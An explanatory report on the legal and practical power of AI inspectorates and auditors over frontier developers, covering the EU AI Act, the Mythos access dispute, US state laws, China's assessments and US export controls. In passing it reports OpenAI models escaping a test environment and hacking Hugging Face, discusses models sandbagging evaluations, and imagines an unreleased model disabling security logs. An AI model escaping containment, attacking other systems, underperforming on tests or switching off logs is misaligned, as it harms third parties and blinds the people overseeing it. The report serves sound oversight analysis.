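# How much power government AI inspectorates and internal safety auditors have over AI developers

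## Who inspects AI developers and what makes an inspector powerful

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train and release advanced general-purpose AI models. Government inspectorates, internal safety auditors and outside assessors now check whether they do so safely.

An inspectorate is a public body whose staff examine developers' models, records or practices. The main current example is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office gained the power to compel and fine developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Other governments inspect by agreement with developers. For instance, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward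 safety* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department signed deals in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

An internal safety auditor is an employee or team inside a developer that checks safety work it did not do itself and reports to senior management or the board. Six companies have promised the White House that they will form internal teams to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Whether those teams count as auditors will depend on their job, because a team that reports on safety tests it ran itself is checking its own work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how internal auditors in other industries report directly to the board and are supposed to have unrestricted access to internal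 information. The paper found little evidence of checks at AI developers that reached company-wide governance.

An outside assessor examines a developer by agreement or under a legal duty, and is neither the developer nor a government. METR, an independent research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts that review among the first real audits in the field, though at the lowest of its four levels of assurance. Some outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, work inside a developer for weeks or months with access close to an employee's.

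### Audit, evaluation, supervision and inspection

People use these four words loosely, which can benefit developers. A company that advertises an outside audit may have had only a week of testing.

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. It produces a measurement, such as the number of hacking exercises a model solved out of 50. Verification is narrower and confirms whether one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. Where there is no law or industry standard, the auditor can only check the developer against its own published promises, and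 a developer that promised little will pass easily.

Supervision is an ongoing relationship between public officials and the companies they oversee. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills takes the idea from banking, where supervisors read internal documents, interview staff at every level, look at new products before they reach the market and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. Supervisors can gather non-public information outside the normal investigation process, and they can choose how to act on it, from giving informal guidance to delaying a launch. For AI, Wills proposes that legislators forbid companies from certain activities, such as training a model above some threshold of computing power, unless they submit to supervision.

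Inspection means examining models, records or premises directly instead of relying on what the company submits. Supervisors and auditors may both inspect, and either may run an evaluation as part of an inspection. But officials who visit a company once a year and have no say in what happens afterwards are not supervising it.

### Why the developer starts ahead

An AI inspector can buy access only to the version of a model on sale, and only through an interface that the developer runs, whereas a food inspector can buy the product and take it to a laboratory. The weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, stay on the developer's machines, as do any unreleased models that the company uses internally. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access, meaning that, like any customer, they could see only what went into a model and what came out.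 The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported in July 2026 that the EU's AI Office and its external evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

The developer also holds the records, and an official who first hears of an incident from the company's own account has little idea what other records to ask for. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where other companies develop and share AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The AI Office later found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about that and another incident were insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays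 reporting by Euronews.

An inspector's power also depends on its expertise. The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Hiring outside help does not solve the problem, because there are even fewer independent evaluators who could assess the most advanced models than there are people in the office's own team (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Developers can also pay much higher salaries than a government can.

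Finally, the developer decides when a model is ready to show to anybody and when to release it. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days. At that pace, an inspector who needs four months to examine a model properly will finish after its successor has come out. Developers also update models already on sale, often without letting outsiders examine them again.

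### Formal authority and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why the right to decide sometimes gives its holder little power. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

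Their model has two people in it. A principal (think of a board) has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent (a manager) can propose one. At the start neither knows which projects are any good. Each can make an effort to find out: the principal learns everything with probability E and the agent with probability e, and otherwise they learn nothing. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is not, but the agent is, she accepts his proposal. She has good reason to, since some of the projects that she cannot tell apart would be disastrous, and his favourite is likely to suit her at least in part. Let B be what her own favourite is worth to her, and α the share of B that she can expect from his favourite. Her expected payoff is then:

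E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her own effort

Suppose an overstretched principal holds all of the formal authority but has a 10% chance of being informed, while the agent has a 90% chance. She makes the choice herself 10% of the time. The agent's preferred option goes ahead 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). In the remaining 9%, neither is informed and nothing happens.

In the model, a principal with many agents to watch learns less about each and ends up endorsing projects she would otherwise have rejected. The shorter a product's life, the more urgent the decision and the less thoroughly she checks it. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who take no interest until the annual report arrives, by which time they usually have to approve it. The principal also puts in less effort when she thinks the agent's interests match her own, and when she expects him to be well informed,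 so a developer with a reputation for competence can probably expect a lighter check, whether or not the reputation is deserved.

An agent whose interests differ enough from the principal's also does better to withhold information that would make her own investigation easier, because once informed she would overrule him. If the same is true of AI developers, an inspector who can block a release may hear less from the developer than an adviser with no powers would.

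Aghion and Tirole's model fits AI inspection imperfectly, because it describes organisations in which the principal hires the agent and wants projects to go ahead, and no inspector hired the developer. They also distinguish their model from simple monitoring, where everybody knows in advance what the offence is, such as cheating on taxes, and more checking simply improves behaviour. Some of an AI inspector's work is simple monitoring, such as checking whether a company filed its report, but the harder part is not, because nobody knows beforehand everything that a new AI model can do.

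An inspector's formal authority is what a law, contract or company charter entitles it to demand or order. Its effective power is how much it can change what a developer does in practice.

A hypothetical agency has stop authority, the right to block any release, but its staff have no access to the models and know only what the developer reports. From experience, they estimate that one new model in ten has a serious flaw, and they would block a release if they put the chance of a flaw above one in five. If the developer sends a reassuring report whether or not a model is flawed, the staff can't use the reports to tell flawed models from sound ones. Their estimate stays at one in ten, so if they review ten models, one of them flawed, they approve all ten. A stricter agency with the same information and a threshold of one in twenty would be equally unable to tell the models apart and would block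 all ten, nine of them unnecessarily. A government would be unlikely to tolerate that for long.

An agency can still use its veto to get information. Aghion and Tirole show in a footnote that an uninformed principal can do this if at least one of the projects would harm her and the agent's evidence is "hard", meaning that she can check it once she has it. She approves nothing until he has ruled out the harmful project. The agency could likewise refuse to consider any release without test records that its own staff can check. This works only if the developer believes the agency will keep refusing, which may be difficult once the developer has announced a launch date. A lot of safety evidence is also soft. Inspectors can check a log of a model's answers fairly easily, but it is much harder to check a tester's judgement that the team tried hard enough to bring out the worst the model could do.

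Information can also give influence to a body that cannot give orders. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems while testing models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them. These may have been the easier cases, since a developer generally wants to know about a flaw it can patch. Influence is harder to exert when a finding would mean cancelling a launch, particularly for an outside assessor who relies on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

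A government inspectorate may have legal authority but lack information about the developer. An internal safety auditor has much better access to that information but works for the people it might have to stop. An outside assessor usually has whatever access and authority its contract provides.

### Five questions to ask about any inspector

The answers to five questions show how much effective power an inspector has, whatever kind of body it is. The questions are in roughly the order they arise during an inspection.

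1. Can the inspector get in? Some inspectors have a legal right to examine a developer. Others need an invitation, which the developer can withdraw or simply not renew.
2. Who sets the scope? Somebody has to decide which models, teams and dates the inspection covers. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments concentrate on the models themselves and seldom reach a company's safety culture or the way it manages risk.
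3. What evidence can it see? Black-box access is the least an inspector can have. White-box access adds the model's internal workings, such as its weights and activations (the signals inside the model as it runs). Documents and interviews with staff matter too, since no amount of testing will show who overruled whom.
4. Who controls the report? A developer may have a redaction right, a contractual right to remove material before publication. There are decent reasons for some secrecy, and one compromise is to publish a summary while the board, and in some cases a regulator, reads the whole thing.
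5. What follows from a bad finding? It could be a fine, an order to change something or a delayed release. It could also be nothing.

The answers are rarely a simple yes or no, and a strong answer to one question can partly make up for a weak answer to another. An assessor who cannot order anything but can publish freely may still cause a developer to lose customers or insurance cover. But one outright "no" can cancel the other four answers.

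An inspectorate could have a legal right of entry, publish its reports unedited and impose heavy fines, yet still miss a serious problem if the developer sets the scope of the inspection. Within that scope, inspectors might be able to read every log and question any employee. But if the developer limited the inspection to models on sale to customers, they could spend two months on its chatbot and find little wrong while its most capable model, which is unreleased and writes the company's own software, was switching off the security logs on the machines where it works. The inspectors would publish a clean, accurate report without ever examining that model, and the developer could quote the report to anyone who asked about safety.

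Real inspections could easily miss the same thing. Gomez and colleagues note that outside checks largely leave out the risks from developers' internal use of models before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a test environment, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported questions about whether the AI Act covers such escapes.

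## Checking what the law lets an inspector demand

The EU AI Act gives officials the right to see a developer's documents and test its models, and a developer can be fined just for refusing. California and New York require developers to report certain incidents to the state but give no official the right to come in and test a model. China requires developers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch.

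### Documents, models and orders under the EU AI Act

The act's rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and AI agents, have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. A developer may therefore tell an inspector that the duties do not yet apply to an older model.

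The mildest power is the request for information. Under Article 91 the Commission can ask for the documentation that the act already obliges a developer to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. It needs no evidence of wrongdoing, and no court or national government has to approve. A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office can also prompt a request if it explains why it needs the information. In each request the Commission has to state what it wants, why and by when, and mention the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. A developer can reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

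Officials must specify the information they want, which helps the developer a little because they can't name records they don't know exist. The fine for an incomplete answer deters the developer only if someone might later find out what was missing.

Under Article 92, the AI Office may test the model itself only if the information it obtained under Article 91 was not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A systemic risk is one from the most capable models that is serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Such an investigation typically follows an alert from the scientific panel, but the article does not require an alert. In both cases the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states' governments but cannot veto the test.

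The office can open a systemic-risk investigation no matter how complete a developer's documents are, so a developer could not delay that kind of evaluation by arguing that the office should ask for more documents first. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, made a similar argument when it asked the Commission to treat model access as a last resort.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, officials have to ask the developer for access to its model and wait for the developer to provide it. If the developer refuses, they can punish the refusal, but they have no way to obtain the model's weights. The article does not mention entering a company's premises, whereas EU competition officials can arrive at an office unannounced and copy its files.

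Article 93 covers what the Commission can tell a developer to do. It uses the word "request", though ignoring one is finable. The Commission can request three kinds of measure, and their conditions are oddly different:

- Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright policy and having a representative in the EU. The Commission can request these wherever they are necessary and appropriate.
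- Steps to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can request these only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".
- Restricting a model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it. Here the article again asks only that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the extra safety duties for the most capable models. So on paper the Commission could ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market without having tested it, but would need an evaluation before asking for better safeguards against a systemic risk. A court would probably expect strong grounds for a withdrawal, and testing would provide the best ones. In practice, a developer that delays access to its model therefore also delays most of the measures the Commission could request.

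The developer can also offer, during talks, to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases in which companies change their behaviour without being found to have broken the law. This gets a change quickly, but the developer proposes its own remedy.

The developer has a right to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. Article 94 applies this right from Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the checking of products on sale. Officials must give the exact grounds for a measure and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to comment. In urgent cases they can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

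### Fines for keeping inspectors out

Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the act's rules, mishandles an information request, ignores a requested measure or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine for each is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

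Christoph gives a lower maximum fine for obstruction, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the Commission's published text of the article has no such lower tier. With a 1% maximum for obstruction, a developer hiding a breach that could bring a 3% fine would save money by keeping inspectors out. If the maximums are equal, obstruction doesn't reduce the worst-case fine, though the developer might still refuse inspectors in the hope that nobody ever proves the breach.

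The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's side before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

It is less clear whether the Commission can charge a developer for every further day of refusal. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written in April 2026 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, points out that Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but gives no grounds, procedure or maximum for them, whereas the EU's two main laws on digital platforms give all three. The Commission did not fill this gap when it adopted its detailed rules in July. A rich developer could perhaps pay one fine and keep refusing until the Commission had built a second case.

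### Weights, source code and an employee's access

Article 92 mentions access through APIs (the interfaces other software uses to send requests to a model) and through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Developers could have disputed what that covers, but the European Commission settled much of it in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026. The regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

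The Commission can now ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and the list is open-ended. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so a developer could argue that API access is enough.

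The Commission may set minimum technical requirements as well, including how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. Without them, a developer could technically comply while making access too slow to be useful. If a test needed 50,000 queries and the developer's interface accepted one a minute, the test would take about five weeks. The regulation also forbids technical restrictions that would materially impede an evaluation.

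Uuk's case for the deeper access rests partly on METR's experience. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its methods could not reliably catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Inspectors who can see a model's internal reasoning are more likely to notice it.

The Commission can even make a developer stop logging what inspectors do with the model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Uuk supported this because a developer that watched the tests could adapt the model to them. CCIA Europe wanted the power removed, arguing that logs are a basic security measure and that the act requires developers to protect their most capable models against cyberattack. That worry is reasonable where inspectors have access to the weights, since a thief who got in through the inspectors' account would leave less of a trail.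 CCIA Europe instead proposed a controlled test environment in which logging continues under confidentiality commitments. But the developer would presumably run that environment, so inspectors would have to trust it not to read the logs.

Outside assessors can do the testing for the Commission. The Commission normally finds them through a public call and may keep a standing list, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider assessors' ownership ties and any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer may object to an assessor in writing, but the objection ends the appointment only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the assessor does not meet the criteria. Developers will therefore rarely be able to choose their examiners this way.

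### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The Commission published a draft in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes the draft at length. Comparing it with the adopted regulation shows that both industry and campaigners got some of what they wanted.

| Subject | March 2026 draft | Adopted in July 2026 |
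|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Developer may have to "disable and remove" them | Developer may have to disable them |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Those words are gone, but the grounds listed are still only examples |
| Assessors' conflicts of interest | No declaration required | Every assessor must make a declaration |
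| Developer's objection to an assessor | No formal route | Written observations |
| Dismissing an assessor | No provision | Commission may end the appointment on listed grounds |
| Emergency measures before a case opens | Included | Included |

CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks to answer findings, and up to two months in complex cases. The Future of Life Institute had asked for the declarations of interest and the power to dismiss assessors. It had also wanted a minimum length for evaluations and a duty to publish the results, but the adopted regulation includes neither. The regulation also does not expressly mention versions of a model without safeguards, which Uuk wanted inspectors to test because safeguards can hide what a model can do. The Commission could still try to demand such a version as one of the elements "necessary" for its evaluation.

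The biggest dispute was over emergency measures. The regulation lets the Commission act before it opens a case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. The Commission can even keep a model off the market, which is the closest thing it has to a power to stop a model quickly. But there must be an apparent breach of the act, so the Commission could not use these measures against a model that looked dangerous but broke no rule.

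CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had no right to give itself this power, because an implementing regulation can't go further than the law it implements, and the AI Act allows such measures only for AI systems (finished products such as a chatbot), not for the models inside them. Uuk called the power indispensable, since harm from a faulty model can spread quickly through all the products built on it. Both could be right, because a power can be badly needed and still lack a legal basis. A developer whose launch the Commission blocked would have every reason to challenge the power in court. If the court agreed with CCIA Europe, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93, which requires a prior hearing except in urgent cases.

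A Commission decision stays in force during a court challenge unless a judge suspends it. A developer can also request an extension before a deadline expires, and the Commission must consider whether granting it would harm the investigation. Waiting is unlikely to let a developer escape a fine. The Commission has five years to impose one, and each new step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The period is also paused while a case is before the Court. But major releases are a few months apart, so a fine imposed after three years would concern a model that few people still use.

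### The dispute over Mythos

None of these powers was in force in spring 2026, when EU officials wanted access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic had kept the model from general release because of its skill at hacking and was sharing it with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious and previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* (2026). European officials feared what attackers could do with it and wanted to use it to find weaknesses in Europe's systems.

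The Commission could only ask for access. By mid-May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting it, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

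On 11 May OpenAI offered the EU access to its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model*). The offer was good publicity for OpenAI, and it made Anthropic's position harder to defend because a competitor was now willing to share a similar model. Regnier added to the pressure by saying that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

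Anthropic gave way in principle about three weeks after OpenAI's offer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, though the two sides still had to agree on terms and on how ENISA would keep the model secure.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company switched both models off worldwide, according to Techzine. ENISA lost its access, but some early testers, including the companies Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). The department lifted the order on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*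 (2026) criticised the administration's approach as volatile.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, finally got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September (Euronews, 2026, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*). Anthropic allows the agency to use the model only for defence. ENISA did not yet have access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1 (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI*).

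Access came about five weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The powers may have helped, because Anthropic knew from May that they would take effect in August. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before they took effect, and the American order accounts for part of the delay.

Even the new powers would not have given ENISA what it wanted, which was a tool for defending European networks. Under Article 92, the AI Office could now demand access to Mythos, including its weights, but only to evaluate it. ENISA would still need Anthropic's agreement today, and Anthropic would still largely set the terms. The Commission seems to have noticed the gap. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes a Commission action plan from July that aims to create "structured mechanisms" for secure access to advanced systems.

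Even for an evaluation, a developer in Anthropic's position could make two further arguments. The act's powers apply to companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, so a developer that shares its strongest model only with selected partners might claim it has not put that model on the European market. And if the US government again barred foreigners from access, the developer could say it was obeying its own government. The Commission can fine a developer only for intentional or negligent failures, so it would have to decide whether obeying a US order counts as one.

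### What developers must report in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

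SB 53 gives neither the office nor the attorney general a right to enter a developer's premises or test a model. The office depends on the developer to recognise an incident, decide that it meets the definition, and describe it accurately. A lawsuit could uncover internal documents, but somebody would have to suspect a violation first. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the state's best chance of learning about an incident that a company has not reported.

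The definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53 has already proved narrow. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reportedly had no duty to tell the state. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) explains that the law defines these incidents around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The break-in began during a test and is not known to have hurt anyone.

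Excluding evaluations makes sense as long as the test stays contained. Developers provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and the state would learn little from a report every time a model tried to deceive a tester. But once a model escapes and attacks another company, it matters little to the victim that the attack began as an experiment. A definition based on where the effects occurred would have covered this incident without making developers report ordinary tests.

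New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same approach but sets a shorter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As amended, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York cannot yet enforce it as of December 2026. Legislators in both states dropped requirements for outside audits from their bills before passing them.

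The two states will often get less information than the EU, but they may get it sooner. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, whether or not an official asks, whereas EU officials must first make a request to get information under Article 91. The EU also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, though it is unclear whether this covers a model escaping from a test.

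### China's assessment before release

Article 17 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Filing works much like a licence. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes lists of the services that have completed the process, and a developer that launches without completing it risks an order to stop.

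A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 shows what an assessment involves. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. When human reviewers check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

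Like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, China's regulator approves nothing until it has evidence it can check. Officials can put the same questions to the model and compare the results. They also don't have to argue for access, because the developer loses money while the service waits for approval. A slow answer therefore delays the developer, whereas in the EU it generally delays the inspector.

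The Chinese authorities also keep some power after release. Article 19 of the measures requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work, and give officials technical support.

Many of the assessment's 31 risks concern what a chatbot says, including content that violates "core socialist values", discriminates, or infringes other people's rights. A model could pass with full marks and still be very good at breaking into computers. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer can run its most capable model internally for as long as it likes without an assessment.

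## Judging a government's leverage where it has no legal right to inspect

Neither the US federal government nor the British government has a law like Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which lets officials demand a model for testing. Developers let both governments test models anyway. In June 2026 the US government also used powers that Congress created to control exports to get two models withdrawn.

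### What developers share with the American and British institutes

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with it in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

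Under these agreements, developers give CAISI models before public release, and the centre can keep assessing them afterwards. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers learn little about a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to help with one, and criminals may later find a way around the refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

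EU officials might have to argue for access to such versions, but developers already give them to CAISI voluntarily. One possible reason is that, in Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent has less to fear from informing someone who can't overrule him.

Developers also get help in return, because officials know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company can't easily find out. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer for the user. An attacker could have used the flaws to take control of that computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

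Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also works by agreement. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of safeguards and versions of models with some protections removed, and the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

The developer largely decides how early testers get a model. In December 2024, the two institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model and cautioned that they had conducted it with limited time and resources.

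If a developer refuses, neither body can fine it or order it to hand over the model. NIST's announcement mentions no penalty for refusing, and it describes the changes that follow from testing as "voluntary product improvements". At the UK's AI summit in November 2023, leading developers backed government testing of models before release, but Politico reported the following April that several of them had not yet allowed the British institute to do it. Access improved later that year without any change in the law, so persuasion can work, though slowly.

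If a developer refuses to cooperate, an institute can still test whatever the developer sells or publishes. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 without the company's help, because anyone could download the weights. An institute can also complain to a minister or to the press. But if it embarrasses one developer, others may be slower to send it models, so it will probably save its complaints for serious cases.

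Developers are more likely to cooperate only partly. A company can give testers a model three days before launch, or an early version that differs from the one it will sell, and still truthfully announce that the government tested it. The figure of 40 evaluations is therefore weak evidence of leverage. Better evidence would be how many days the testers had and whether their findings led any developer to postpone a launch.

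### From a voluntary order to a withdrawal in ten days

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as a way to advance innovation, strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. The order called for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government see the most capable models up to 30 days before release, a review that officials had scaled back during drafting. It disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Because 30 days was a maximum, a developer that offered five would still have met the order's terms.

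Ten days later the Commerce Department banned foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which led Anthropic to switch both models off. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even within the United States, which is presumably why the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. A company with customers around the world can't easily check each one's nationality, so the order was close to a ban on the models themselves. The department lifted it on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

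Anthropic had good reason to comply quickly. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who deliberately breaks the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. A fine under the EU AI Act falls on the company, which can treat it as a cost of doing business.

Lawfare reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI may have agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic, though it may also have had its own doubts about releasing the model widely.

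The administration also wrote the review framework the June order called for, but kept it confidential. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that any framework for reviewing the most advanced models must be public and that officials should develop it transparently. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

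### How a ban on exports can get testers in

Export controls are a poor tool for inspecting a developer. They let officials decide who may receive a technology, and Congress designed them to keep weapons and other sensitive goods away from foreign rivals. Export officials can check a company's records for export violations, but they have no general right to question its staff about safety tests.

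They also sort people by nationality, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is. The June order covered a French hospital that wanted to secure its network but not an American criminal. A developer that used its strongest model only internally, with only American staff, could avoid this kind of ban entirely. Few developers would find that easy, since they employ many researchers from abroad.

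Export controls do give the government something to bargain with. CAISI and the export officials work in the same department under the same secretary, so a developer that refuses CAISI's testing has to consider how the rest of the department might respond, even if no official makes an explicit threat.

The threat helps CAISI only if cooperating makes a ban less likely. Suppose that sharing a model early costs a developer C, mostly through delay, and that a ban would cost it L. Let r be the chance of a ban if the developer refuses to share and s the chance if it agrees. Sharing is then worthwhile when:

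(r − s) × L > C

Suppose sharing costs a developer $10 million and a ban would cost it $500 million. If refusing carries a 5% chance of a ban and sharing a 1% chance, sharing saves the developer an expected $20 million, twice its cost. A government can therefore get a lot of cooperation from a power it rarely uses. But if the developer thinks the chance of a ban is 5% whether or not it shares, sharing saves it nothing. Raising that chance to 20% for all developers, including those that share, would frighten them more but still give them no reason to share.

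Anthropic had one of the two oldest agreements with CAISI, but its models were still the ones withdrawn. It may have held something back in 2026, or officials may have acted for reasons unrelated to access. Relations were already bad. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) mentions that Anthropic had refused to give in to pressure to remove protections from its technology. If other developers concluded that the ban was about politics, they would try to stay on good terms with the White House, which would not require being open with its testers.

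### Quick results or a secret licence

Supporters of the American approach can point to its speed. EU officials spent months in 2026 asking for access to Mythos, and even with their new powers they would normally have to hear Anthropic's side before restricting a model. The Commerce Department got two models withdrawn with one order, and OpenAI then accepted limits on GPT-5.6 without an order. If a model could help attackers break into hospitals or power stations, a delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal. Some secrecy may also be justified, because a public list of what officials look for might show a hostile government which abilities worry them most.

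Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice, even though the June order disclaimed one. This system lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable to applicants. They usually know what to submit, how long the office has to decide and where to appeal. Even in China, developers of public chatbots know the pass mark. American developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials applied the same standard to Anthropic and OpenAI.

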